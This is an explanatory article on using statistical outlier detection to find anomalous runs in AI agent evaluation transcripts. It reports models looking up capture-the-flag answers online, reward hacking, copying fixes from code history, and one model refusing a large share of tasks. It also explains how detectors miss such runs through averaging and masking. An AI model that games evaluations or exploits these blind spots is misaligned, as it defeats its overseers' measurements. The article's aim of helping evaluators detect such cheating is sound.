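# Statistical outlier detection for anomalous model outputs and evaluation transcripts

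## What an outlier is, and why evaluators look for one

Statistical outlier detection is a family of methods for finding the cases in a data set that differ markedly from the rest. Astronomers were writing rules for it in the 1850s, and today banks use it to find odd payments and factories use it to find faulty parts. People who test AI systems want it because their tests produce far more text than anyone can read, so they have to decide which parts to read first.

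An evaluation is a test that gives a model a task, such as fixing a software bug. One attempt by one model at one task is a run. Many models now work as agents, which means that a surrounding program, the scaffold, lets the model call tools, returns the results and repeats the cycle until the attempt ends. The full record of a run is its transcript. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that a transcript typically contains the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. An automatic grader then reduces the run to a score, often just pass or fail, and evaluators average the scores into a pass rate.

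### What the pass rate leaves out

A model can pass a task without solving it. Cybench is a benchmark of 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles from past hacking competitions where contestants prove they solved one by submitting a hidden string, the flag. Former contestants have posted walkthroughs for many of these challenges online. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed its old evaluation logs, it found three Cybench passes in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up the flag or a walkthrough on the web, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had done the same.

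Failures can also mislead evaluators. Transluce, which builds tools for studying agents, found that GPT-4o kept calling software packages that were missing from the environment of InterCode, a benchmark that evaluators often use to assess cyber risk. Adding the packages, without changing the model, raised GPT-4o's solve rate from 68.6% to 78%.

Sometimes the grading is at fault. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five software engineers reviewed each suspect task in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from real changes to software projects. They judged 249 of its 731 public tasks broken, while a parallel review by AI agents under human supervision judged 200 broken. Some tests were so strict that they rejected working code, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed.

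Anomalous runs can greatly change a headline figure. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts were marked as failures, and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. When they were discarded, it was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. The estimate depended on what had happened inside particular runs, which only the transcripts could show.

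### More text than anyone can read

In an early study of its own transcripts, AISI ran nine models from two unnamed developers on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with ten attempts per model on each task, for a total of 6,390 runs. It allowed each run up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and many of the transcripts exceeded 10,000 words. If 10,000 were the average, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours to read them all, which is more than two years of full-time work.

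Reading a random sample of transcripts can miss rare behaviour. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may not catch it. For example, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the environment instead of doing the task) in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, one of METR's task suites. At that rate, a reader who draws 100 runs at random has about a 50% chance of seeing no cases (0.993^100 ≈ 0.50), and needs about 430 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A method that puts the strange runs first would therefore save a lot of reading, provided that the strange runs are the ones worth reading.

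### Improbable compared with what?

An outlier here is a case that is improbable under a stated reference set, which is the collection of runs that defines what counts as typical. Without a stated reference set, the word "outlier" has no definite meaning. In AISI's study, most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and those with fewer than 100 tended to be successful solves. A run of 60 messages is therefore unusual among all the runs but ordinary among the successful ones, and both descriptions are correct.

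Some outliers come from faulty data, as when a tool crashes or a log breaks off halfway. But any large collection of sound runs also contains a few extreme ones by chance, and deleting those would distort the estimate of what is normal.

An outlier is also not the same thing as misbehaviour. METR saw o3 reward-hack in every run it generated on one task in RE-Bench, its set of AI research problems. If an evaluator compared those runs only with each other, cheating would be typical and an honest run would be the outlier. The evaluator would have to compare them with runs from people or other models for the cheating to stand out.

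A change in the whole population is a separate case. Three of AISI's nine models wrote commentary messages with a median length of nearly 1,000 characters, while the median for the others was 100 characters or less. An evaluator who used the terse models as the reference set would flag many of a wordy model's runs as strange. Those flags would reflect how the model writes in general, so no single run would deserve special attention because of them.

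Rarity and harm, then, vary separately. "Harmful" here means damaging to the conclusion that evaluators want to draw from the test.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | GPT-5 passes three Cybench attempts with help from online solutions (CAISI) | GPT-4o, after repeated failures, writes nonsense about "chestnut facts" (Transluce) |
| Common | A model labelled B4 refuses to engage in about 30% of its attempts (AISI) | Every model tested tries to guess Cybench flags, and no guess ever works (CAISI) |

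Transluce presents the chestnut episode as a surprise but gives no count, so we can only presume it was rare. When outlier detection works, it finds everything in the top row, and a reviewer has to separate the copied flag from the chestnuts. It mostly misses the bottom row, which is tolerable for the flag guessing but serious for B4, because when a model declines a third of the tasks, evaluators can't tell whether it could solve them. AISI first noticed B4's refusals while reading a sample of failed transcripts by hand, then learned how common they were by counting the messages in each transcript. About 30% of B4's transcripts had around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were some version of an apology and a refusal. B4 typically sent these through the flag-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

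A behaviour can also move from one row to another. On SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of software faults that developers had already fixed, CAISI found that o3 passed two of 498 tasks by reading a newer version of the code, and found no such case for the other four models it checked. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that on SWE-bench Pro, 63% of the successful runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the benchmarks differ, Jain counts only successes, and his figure comes from an audit that the software company Cursor carried out with its own AI agent. The gap is still wide enough to show that copying was an anomaly in the first set of runs and the usual route to success in the second. A detector that looked for unusual successes might therefore have found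 the copying in o3's runs, but would very probably have missed it in Opus's.

### Searching for a behaviour by name

In most transcript analysis today, by contrast, evaluators decide what they are looking for and then search every transcript for it. They usually use a scanner, which *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines as any automated method for detecting patterns in logs.

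Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, an open-source program developed with AISI, offers two main kinds of scanner. A pattern scanner looks for fixed strings, such as "password" or "secret". The other kind gives a language model the transcript and a question, such as whether a misconfigured environment prevented the agent from completing its task, and records the answer as yes or no, a number or a category. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made scanners for refusals, signs of evaluation awareness, and calls to unavailable tools.

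A scanner looks for a behaviour that someone has described in advance, so it is clear what a hit means. But someone has to think of the behaviour first and describe it well. Dubois and colleagues began by scanning for the strings "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", then read the transcripts and found clear refusals that contained no obvious keyword. Language-model scanners handle varied wording better but cost more. In its 2025 study, AISI paid roughly £30 to check 90 transcripts of failed runs for a single statement. Checking all 6,390 transcripts at that rate would cost about £2,100 per statement, though the true figure would be lower because the successful runs were shorter.

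Docent, Transluce's tool, only partly fits this description. Users can write a rubric for a named behaviour, such as sycophancy, and a language-model judge applies it to each run. But Transluce also provides an agent that looks for failure modes nobody has specified, and a clustering function that groups similar runs. These features help find unexpected behaviour, though clustering can miss a single bizarre run because it may not belong to any group.

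Outlier detection doesn't require evaluators to name the behaviour they are looking for. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a case that needed hardly any statistics. Over one weekend, a model in training rose 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, to about 64%, with no matching gain on other benchmarks. The mismatch made the developers suspicious, and they soon found that the agent had been retrieving reference solutions from the project's version history. For individual runs, Dubois and colleagues similarly recommend computing simple summaries such as message and token counts, looking at the extremes, and reading the successes that took suspiciously few steps.

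Outlier detection needs a definition of "typical" that is precise enough to calculate with, rather than a name for the behavior evaluators are looking for. It measures only how unusual a transcript is, so someone still has to read the transcript to find out why.

### Typical, in numbers

The simplest definition of typical uses averages and spreads. Suppose that a reference set consists of five invented runs, with two measurements on each.

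| Run | Messages by the agent | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 150 | 150 |
| 3 | 200 | 140 |
| 4 | 250 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 230 |

The mean is the sum divided by the number of runs, which gives 200 messages and 160 tool calls. The variance measures spread. It is the sum of each run's squared distance from the mean, divided by one less than the number of runs, which gives 25,000 / 4 = 6,250 for messages and 13,400 / 4 = 3,350 for tool calls. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 79 messages and 58 tool calls. Because it is in the original units, we can use it to measure how far a run is from the mean. For example, a run with 279 messages is one standard deviation above the mean.

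Measuring distance in standard deviations also shows why common problems go unnoticed. If refusal is recorded as 1 and compliance as 0, and a share p of the runs are refusals, the mean is p and the variance is very nearly p(1 − p). Each refusal is then about √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. When 1% of runs are refusals, that distance is about 10. When 30% are, as with B4, it is about 1.5, which is too small to draw attention.

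Messages and tool calls also rise together, which covariance measures and the two variances do not. To calculate it, we multiply each run's two distances from the means, keeping their signs, then add up the products and again divide by four. This gives 17,500 / 4 = 4,375, which is positive because runs with many messages tend to have many tool calls. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1 and here is about 0.96. The covariance matrix is a square table with the variances (6,250 and 3,350) on the diagonal and the covariance (4,375) in the two remaining cells. With 50 measurements per run, it would have 50 rows and 50 columns.

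Calculating probabilities from means and covariances requires an assumption about the shape of the data, and the standard choice is the normal distribution, or bell curve. In a normal distribution, about one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, so 6,390 ordinary runs would produce about 17 such values on any one measurement. The multivariate normal distribution extends the bell curve to several measurements at once, with its centre set by the means and its shape by the covariance matrix. For two measurements that tend to rise together, it looks like a hill whose oval contour lines stretch in the direction of their shared increase.

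A new run might have 270 messages and 110 tool calls. Each number is within 0.9 standard deviations of its mean, but the combination is very unusual. In the reference set, each additional message goes with 0.7 of a tool call (4,375 / 6,250), so a run with 270 messages should have about 209 calls, with a typical scatter of 17. The new run has 99 fewer calls than expected, nearly six times that scatter. In AISI's transcripts, a similar combination of long messages and few tool calls marked agents that had given up on the task.

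Five runs are far too few to trust, and measurements from transcripts often don't follow a bell curve. One of AISI's models left more than three quarters of its commentary messages empty, so most of its message lengths were exactly zero. Probabilities calculated by assuming a bell curve can be badly wrong for data like this.

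## Turning a transcript into numbers

The run with 270 messages and 110 tool calls looked strange only because someone had chosen to count messages and tool calls. An evaluator makes several such choices before running any statistics, and no later calculation can recover a difference that the chosen measurements miss. Together, the measurements for one case form a list of numbers called a feature vector.

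### What counts as one case

A case can be a token, an action, a run or a whole model. Token-level scores can pick out a single invented name in a long answer, but most tokens mean little on their own. An action, or step, is one move by the agent, usually with the reasoning before it and the environment's response. It is the natural unit for finding where a run went wrong.

The number of actions in a transcript depends on how an action is defined. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, counts a search call with three queries as one tool call but three operations. Its runs averaged 36.7 tool calls and 57.3 operations. If an evaluator counts only calls, an agent that bundles its queries will look less active than one that sends them separately, even when both do the same work.

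Analysts usually treat each run as one case when deciding which transcripts to read. Treating each model as one case suits questions about a model's general habits, such as refusing a third of all tasks, but it leaves very little data. AISI's 6,390 runs would become nine cases.

The unit also limits which comparisons make sense. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes coding agents that attempted each task five times. On some tasks, Claude or GPT-5 submitted a fix every time and the fix never worked. The five patches shared 36% to 41% of their distinct code tokens, compared with 10% or less for patches to different tasks. The agent had made much the same mistake five times, so an evaluator who compared the attempts only with one another would have found none of them unusual.

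### Counts

The easiest features to compute are counts of tokens, messages, tool calls, errors and seconds, which require only the logs. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) took 16 features from each run of two assistants, one for stock-market questions and one for research and writing. A detector trained only on normal runs classified 96% of the stock-market runs correctly, and path features such as the numbers of tool calls, steps and agents were among the most informative.

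That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a high tool count was close to being part of the definition of an anomaly. One of the three grounds on which Pathak and colleagues labelled a run anomalous was that it used some agent or tool more than once, and this applied to about half of the anomalies. The anomalies the detector missed tended to be short runs that took a wrong path without repeating anything or raising an error.

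*Confident and Wrong* found a similar divide. A rule that looked for any sequence of three commands occurring at least three times caught every task on which Gemini never submitted an answer, with no false alarms on Claude or GPT-5. Run length was a much weaker guide to confidently wrong fixes, with a correlation of −0.26. Counts work well for catching agents that loop or stall, but an agent that reads the answer key can make the same number of calls as one that reads the documentation.

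### Text embeddings

An embedding is a feature vector that a neural network computes from text so that similar texts have nearby vectors. Computing one requires only the transcript, and it can capture unusual content that no count would. The evaluator must choose an embedding model and a detector to run on its output, and the choice of embedding model can matter a great deal.

In *TEXT-ADBENCH*, Xiao and Fan (2025) combined 33 embeddings with ten general-purpose detectors on collections of news, emails, film reviews and other texts. In each collection, they treated some categories as normal and the rest as anomalies. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal text, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

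The best detector on average was one of the simplest, scoring a text by the distance to its third-nearest neighbour among the normal texts. Its average AUROC was 0.70 with embeddings from BERT, a language model released in 2018, and 0.91 with the best embedding for each test. Detectors built on deep neural networks had no advantage over simple ones. The choice of detector still made some difference. Isolation forest, which scores a text by how few random splits of the data separate it from the rest, reached only 0.81 with its own best embeddings.

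The 0.91 is optimistic, because choosing the best embedding for each test required knowing which texts were anomalies. The same detector averaged 0.78 across all the embeddings. An evaluator who has no labelled anomalies for choosing an embedding should expect a score closer to 0.78.

The type of anomaly mattered too. When the normal texts were Wikipedia entries from one category and the anomalies came from other categories, the best combinations reached 0.98 or more. When the normal texts were positive film reviews and the anomalies were negative ones, the best combination reached 0.85 on one review collection and 0.73 on the other, IMDB. On IMDB, the average over detectors was between 0.44 and 0.56 for every embedding. Embeddings seem to reflect mainly what a text is about, so they may not separate a run that copies a bug fix from one that works it out, because both are about the same bug.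 This is one reason to summarise the agent's actions before embedding them.

Transcripts can also be too long to embed whole. BERT accepts 512 tokens at a time, and the longest limit among Xiao and Fan's models was 32,768. GLM-5.2's runs in *SearchAuditor* came to about 118,000 tokens. Evaluators have to cut such a transcript short, or embed it in pieces and combine the embeddings.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested embeddings on actual agent runs from τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers. In one run, the agent tried to exchange an order using the placeholder number #W0000000, which it had never looked up. The request was worded like any other, so its embedding stayed close to normal. Embeddings did pick out runs where the agent gave up at once and transferred the customer to a human,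 because the wording was distinctive.

They also found that the result depended on which model played the customer, even though they embedded only the agent's side of the conversation. The text embedding had an AUROC of 0.805 with GPT-4o as the customer and 0.547 with an open model. The open-model set had only 13 successful runs to serve as a reference, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

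### Internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Only someone who runs the model can record them, so outside evaluators usually have them only for models with public weights. Naagarajan and Streif recorded the final layer's activations just before each action, which required no extra model call.

The activations gave 4,096 numbers per step for Llama-3.1-8B and 8,192 for Llama-3.1-70B, so an evaluator can't simply put the two models' runs in one table. They flagged runs with made-up arguments that the text embedding missed, and on the larger τ-bench set they separated failures from successes better than text or length did. They were weaker on one-step hand-offs, where there was little to measure.

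### Logarithms, scaling and the task's usual value

Counts usually have a long upper tail. In *SearchAuditor*, tool calls per run averaged 36.7 and ranged from 3 to 201, so a detector that works on raw counts will mostly flag long runs.

Taking logarithms of the counts replaces differences with ratios. The longest run made 5.5 times the average number of calls, and the shortest made about a twelfth of the average. In natural logarithms, the longest run is 1.7 above the logarithm of the average and the shortest is 2.5 below it, so the shortest run is now the more extreme one. This matters because a success in suspiciously few steps is often worth reading. Zero has no logarithm, so analysts commonly add one to every count first.

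Features also need a common scale. If a detector adds up raw differences, 1,000 extra tokens count a thousand times as much as one extra error. The usual remedy is to subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. But rare events then score very high, as the refusal example showed, so a crash in one run in 1,000 goes to the top of the list. An evaluator who doesn't care about crashes has to drop that feature or give it less weight.

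Tasks differ as well, and hard ones take longer. Suppose three ordinary runs of an easy task make 18, 20 and 22 tool calls, and three of a hard task make 160, 180 and 200. The mean of all six is 100, with a standard deviation of about 89. A new run that makes 60 calls on the easy task is within half a standard deviation of that mean, although it made three times as many calls as usual for the task. The ordinary run with 200 calls is farther from the mean, at 1.1 standard deviations above it.

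To correct this, the evaluator can take logarithms and subtract each task's median. The 60-call run then scores ln 60 − ln 20 ≈ 1.10, and the 200-call run scores ln 200 − ln 180 ≈ 0.11, which puts them in the right order. Similarly, subtracting the average embedding of a task's runs from each run's embedding removes much of what the runs share, including the topic.

Naagarajan and Streif's results show why a single baseline for all tasks can mislead. Failing runs were longer than successful ones on airline tasks, where length alone had an AUROC of 0.740, but slightly shorter on retail tasks, where the AUROC was 0.456. The pooled AUROC of 0.640 describes neither type of task, so they fitted a separate baseline for each.

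They also removed the effect of length from their other scores by predicting each score from the logarithm of transcript length and keeping only the remainder. The AUROC for activations fell from 0.787 to 0.679, so the activations had partly measured length. This adjustment is useful for judging a feature, but an evaluator looking for suspiciously short runs shouldn't remove length from the final score.

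Subtracting a baseline of the model's own usual behaviour also removes its usual misbehaviour, such as o3's constant cheating on one RE-Bench task. A baseline from people or other models avoids this.

The baseline for a run should also exclude that run. If a task has five attempts and one is extreme, including that attempt moves the task's mean a fifth of the way towards it. On one set of 165 runs, Naagarajan and Streif's text embedding had an AUROC of 0.857 when the successful runs were scored against a reference that included them, and 0.805 when each was left out in turn. The first figure was higher only because those runs were partly compared with themselves. Repeated attempts at one task are also not independent, so five of them carry less information than five unrelated runs.

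### How an average hides a bad step

The obvious way to turn step scores into one score per run is to average them. If step scores vary independently with standard deviation σ, the average of n steps has a standard deviation of σ/√n, which is σ/10 for a run of 100 steps. To move that average by three of its standard deviations, or 0.3σ, a single bad step must deviate by 100 × 0.3σ = 30σ.

A step that deviates by 6σ would be extraordinary on its own, but in a 100-step run it moves the average by only 0.06σ, or 0.6 of the average's standard deviation. To move the average by three of its standard deviations, a single step must deviate by 3σ√n if the steps are independent, which is about 9.5σ for 10 steps and 60σ for 400. Steps in real runs tend to resemble one another, which raises the required deviation. If every pair of steps has a correlation of 0.1, the average over 100 steps has a standard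 deviation of σ√((1 + 99 × 0.1)/100) ≈ 0.33σ, and the bad step must deviate by 99σ instead of 30σ.

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) attributes the failure of standard detectors on agents' plans to this kind of dilution. He took valid plans and had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into each. For example, GPT-5 added a step to search for new applications to a plan for changing a customer's phone services. He embedded each step, averaged the embeddings and gave the averages to three detectors.

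Advani reports F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that are anomalous) with recall (the share of anomalous runs that the detector flags). The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a detector scores well only if both are high. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, reached an F1 of 0.69. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal cases, reached 0.55, and isolation forest reached 0.53.

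These are very poor results. The test set had 1,000 valid plans and 836 corrupted ones, so a rule that flagged everything would have had a precision of 0.46, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.63. Two of the three detectors had a lower F1 than that, and their precisions, 0.45 and 0.43, were about what flagging plans at random would give.

Advani's own model reads the step embeddings in order and compresses them into 128 numbers. Training minimises the contrastive loss plus half the reconstruction loss. The reconstruction loss is low when the network can rebuild the sequence of steps from the 128 numbers. The contrastive loss is low when a plan lies closer to the description of its own task than other plans do. The model reached an F1 of 0.92 on the same test set. On separate validation data, it reached 0.75 with reconstruction alone and 0.82 with the contrastive part alone.

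Averaging probably does not explain the whole gap. An earlier version that compared each plan with its task but ignored the order of the steps also reached about 0.82. The three standard detectors were not given the task. The plans could also be short. In the phone example, two of the six steps were inserted, and by the arithmetic above each would need to deviate by only about 3.7σ. Giving the detector the task probably helped at least as much as giving it the order of the steps.

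The new model's F1 was 0.96 on plans of two to five steps but 0.87 on plans of 11 or more, which Advani attributes to compressing every plan into 128 numbers. The model detected 86% and 92% of the failed runs in two outside collections, but those collections contained no normal runs, so they don't measure its false alarm rate.

### Maximum, quantile or average

Taking the maximum over steps avoids dilution, because a step that deviates by 6σ gives the run a score of 6σ however long the run is. But the maximum also rises with run length by chance. If step scores follow a bell curve, about 13% of ordinary 100-step runs contain a step more than 3σ above the mean, compared with about 74% of ordinary 1,000-step runs. An evaluator who uses the maximum should therefore compare runs of similar length.

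A high quantile is less sensitive than the maximum to a single extreme value. The 95th percentile of 100 step scores is roughly the fifth-highest, so one bad step barely affects it, while half a dozen raise it clearly. This helps if isolated spikes are usually noise, but it can miss behaviour that takes only one step, such as reading an answer file. The mean of the three highest scores is a compromise between the two measures.

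Naagarajan and Streif compared several of these rules, but not quantiles. For each step, they used the distance of its activations from those of successful runs. The AUROCs below come from four of their 13 data sets. GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems.

| Runs | Maximum | Mean of top three | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, Llama-3.1-8B, open-model customer | 0.810 | 0.725 | 0.651 | 0.596 |
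| τ-bench, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o customer | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.762 | 0.710 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.809 | 0.853 | 0.840 | 0.656 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.733 | 0.752 | 0.754 | 0.718 |

The maximum was best or tied for best on only three of the 13. Naagarajan and Streif's explanation is that giving up shows in one step, while a wrong calculation mildly disturbs several. This fits how averaging works, because ten mildly odd steps together raise the average, while the other steps dilute a single very odd one.

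*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found a similar result for single long answers. It trained detectors to find false statements from a model's activations at each token, and taking the maximum across tokens beat taking the mean for all three models at both length limits tested. When the limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, two of the models gave answers about four times longer and the advantage of the maximum grew, in one case from 8.1 to 12.1 points of AUROC. The third model's answers only doubled in length, and the advantage stayed at about one point.

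Faults that last for several consecutive steps call for something in between. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a rule that averages the scores within a sliding window and takes the highest average. Ten consecutive steps that each deviate by 2σ would hardly affect the maximum, but their average is more than six standard deviations from what is normal for a ten-step window. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explores this rule and a plain maximum, which is meant to keep a short harmful passage from being diluted in a long context.

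### Faults made on purpose

Choosing among these options requires runs with known faults, which are scarce, so researchers often manufacture them. For *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from 34,436 successful runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks. They changed a step, usually somewhere in the middle, and had a language model write the rest of the run as if the changed step had happened.

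Some changes introduced faulty reasoning or a wrong tool call. Others added a pointless loop or detour, or made the agent continue after the task had become impossible or was already complete. Liu and colleagues knew which step they had changed, so each faulty run was already labeled. They paired the 31,742 faulty runs with their originals, for a total of 63,484 runs. People who checked 500 samples agreed with the labeled type of fault in 96.2% of cases and with its labeled location in 94.5%.

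Their detector, also called TrajAD, is a small language model (Qwen3-4B) that reads the run directly instead of using a feature vector. They trained it on labelled examples to judge whether a run is faulty and identify the first bad step. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty runs, was 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the same model without this training. It correctly located and described the bad step in 54% of cases, while no untrained model reached 10%.

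Unlike outlier detection, TrajAD needs examples of the faults it is meant to find. In the faulty examples, a different language model wrote everything after the changed step, so the detector could partly be recognising the change of model rather than the fault.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the skill carries over to new kinds of task by training on four of the domains and evaluating on the simulated physical tasks. Macro-F1 stayed at 0.83, but the share of bad steps located fell from 53% to 38%. The test can't rule out reliance on the authorship clue, because the same procedure produced the faults in every domain.

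## Measuring distance from the typical run

Once each run has a feature vector, an evaluator needs a single number for how far the run is from the typical one. With one feature, the usual choice is the z-score, the run's distance from the mean in standard deviations. An extreme run shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation, which makes the run look less extreme. This is the z-score's main weakness, and more elaborate measures share it.

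### One feature

Suppose ten runs of the same task made 16, 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 23, 25 and 200 tool calls. The mean is 38.4 and the standard deviation is 56.8, so the run with 200 calls has a z-score of (200 − 38.4)/56.8 ≈ 2.84. It made at least eight times as many calls as any other run, yet an evaluator who flags z-scores above 3 would miss it. The evaluator would miss even a run with 20,000 calls, because no z-score in a set of n runs can exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.85 for ten runs.

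The robust z-score uses the median instead of the mean, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the standard deviation. To find the MAD, we take each run's distance from the median, then take the median of those distances. Here the median is 20.5 calls and the MAD is 2. Analysts multiply the MAD by 1.483 so that it matches the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The long run's robust z-score is therefore 179.5/(1.483 × 2) ≈ 60.

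*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) applied this score, with a cut-off of 3.5, to human ratings of machine-written texts in six Indian languages. It flagged 61 Bengali summaries as outliers in the ratings of how well they covered the source, but no Hindi texts on any criterion. Bengali summaries had the highest ratings and Hindi summaries the lowest. The Bengali ratings probably clustered near the top of the scale, which would make the MAD small and a low rating stand out.

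The robust z-score fails when more than half of the values are identical, because the MAD is then zero. This would happen with the AISI model that left most of its commentary messages empty. An evaluator could use the share of empty messages in each run as the feature instead.

### Several features at once

Suppose an evaluator takes the logarithms of token and tool-call counts and standardises them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is 0.9. Run A scores +2 on both features, so it is a long run with many tool calls. Run B scores +2 on tokens and −2 on tool calls, so the agent wrote a lot but hardly used its tools. The two runs are equally unusual on each feature taken separately, and their squared straight-line distance from the mean is also the same, 2² + 2² = 8.

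To take the correlation into account, we can replace the two features, z₁ and z₂, with their sum and their difference, which are uncorrelated. The sum has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, and the difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. We then square each, divide it by its variance and add the results:

d² = (z₁ + z₂)²/3.8 + (z₁ − z₂)²/0.2

For run A, d² is 16/3.8 + 0 ≈ 4.2. For run B, it is 0 + 16/0.2 = 80. Tokens and tool calls almost always rise together, so a run where they move in opposite directions is far more unusual than one where both are high.

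For any correlation ρ, the formula becomes d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − ρ²). *Bivariate log-symmetric models* (2022) uses this form for pairs of measurements on a logarithmic scale.

With more features, we need matrices. Let x be the run's feature vector, μ the vector of means and Σ the covariance matrix. We can always write Σ as AAᵀ for some matrix A, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Multiplying x − μ by the inverse of A gives a new vector, w = A⁻¹(x − μ), whose entries are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The ordinary squared length of w is then the distance we want:

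d² = wᵀw = (x − μ)ᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

Its square root, d, is the Mahalanobis distance. P. C. Mahalanobis introduced it in 1936, after working on how to compare skulls by their measurements. The distance has no units, so counting tokens in thousands instead of ones doesn't change it.

The run with 270 messages and 110 tool calls, which we compared earlier with five invented runs, has a d² of 34.9. About 0.8 of this comes from its number of messages, and 34.1 comes from having so few tool calls for that many messages.

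### How large is too large?

If the features follow a multivariate normal distribution and we know the true mean and covariance, the p entries of w are independent standard normal draws, and the sum of their squares, d², follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom and mean p. For two features, the probability that d² exceeds a value t is e^(−t/2), so one ordinary run in 1,000 has a d² above 2 ln 1,000 ≈ 13.8. This is the 99.9% limit. Run A is well below it, and about 12% of ordinary runs lie at least as far out. Run B is far above it.

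In practice, evaluators have to estimate the mean and covariance from a reference set of n runs. The exact distribution of d² then depends on whether the run belongs to that set. For a run in the reference set, d² multiplied by n/(n − 1)² follows a beta distribution, which only takes values between 0 and 1:

n/(n − 1)² × d² ~ Beta(p/2, (n − p − 1)/2)

SAS's *The SHEWHART Procedure* credits this result to Gnanadesikan and Kettenring, who derived it in 1972 from earlier work by Wilks. For a new run, which played no part in the estimates, a different multiple of d² follows an F distribution, which has no upper bound:

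n(n − p)/(p(n² − 1)) × d² ~ F(p, n − p)

*Multivariate Control Charts* (2020), a set of slides on monitoring manufacturing, gives both limits for the same squared distance, which engineers in that field call Hotelling's T². With a very large reference set and few features, both distributions approach chi-squared. With a small set, the choice of distribution can reverse a conclusion. For the run with 270 messages, the chi-squared distribution gives a probability of about one in 37 million that an ordinary run would lie that far out. The F distribution, which accounts for the reference set having only five runs, gives one in 24.

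The chi-squared limit can also be too high for any run to reach. Since a beta variable can't exceed 1, the d² of a run in the reference set can't exceed (n − 1)²/n. With ten runs, that maximum is 8.1, but the 99% chi-squared limit for two features is 9.2, so an evaluator who scores ten runs against the mean and covariance of those same runs will never flag one. The exact 99% limit from the beta distribution is about 5.9, which an extreme run can reach.

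The opposite error occurs when the evaluator scores new runs on many features. An ordinary new run has an average d² of p(n² − 1)/(n(n − p − 2)). With 100 reference runs and 50 features, that average is 50 × 9,999/(100 × 48) ≈ 104. The 99% chi-squared limit is 76, so the evaluator would flag more than 80% of ordinary new runs instead of 1%. The exact 99% limit is about 195.

The runs in that reference set would have an average d² of only 49.5, although they are no more typical than the new ones. With so few runs per feature, the reference runs happen to vary very little in some directions, so the variance estimated from them is too small there. New runs vary by the normal amount in those directions, and dividing by the small estimated variance greatly increases their distance.

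*A Bayesian Nonparametric Test for Assessing Multivariate Normality* (2019) repeats a rule of thumb that, for n runs with p features, squared distances (d²) within the sample behave like chi-squared values once n and n − p both exceed 30. A reference set of 100 runs with 50 features meets both conditions, and its average d² of 49.5 is close to the chi-squared average of 50. However, the rule doesn't apply to new runs. To keep their average d² within about 10% of p, an evaluator needs roughly eleven reference runs per feature, or about 570 for 50 features.

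All these calculations assume normal data. If the features have heavier tails, ordinary runs will exceed even the exact limits more often than intended.

### Masking and swamping

Scoring each run against a reference set that leaves it out makes a lone outlier easy to detect. The run with 200 tool calls is about 67 standard deviations above the mean of the other nine runs. But if an eleventh run also made 200 calls, the reference set for each 200-call run would include the other one, and the z-score would drop back to 2.84.

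This is masking, in which outliers distort the mean and covariance so much that their own distances look ordinary. Masking can be severe even in large data sets. If a share ε of the reference runs are identical outliers, the d² of each can't exceed (1 − ε)/ε, however far they are from the other runs. If 100 of 1,000 runs are identical cases of cheating, for example, the maximum is 9, which is just below the 99% limit for two features, so an evaluator using that limit would flag none of them.

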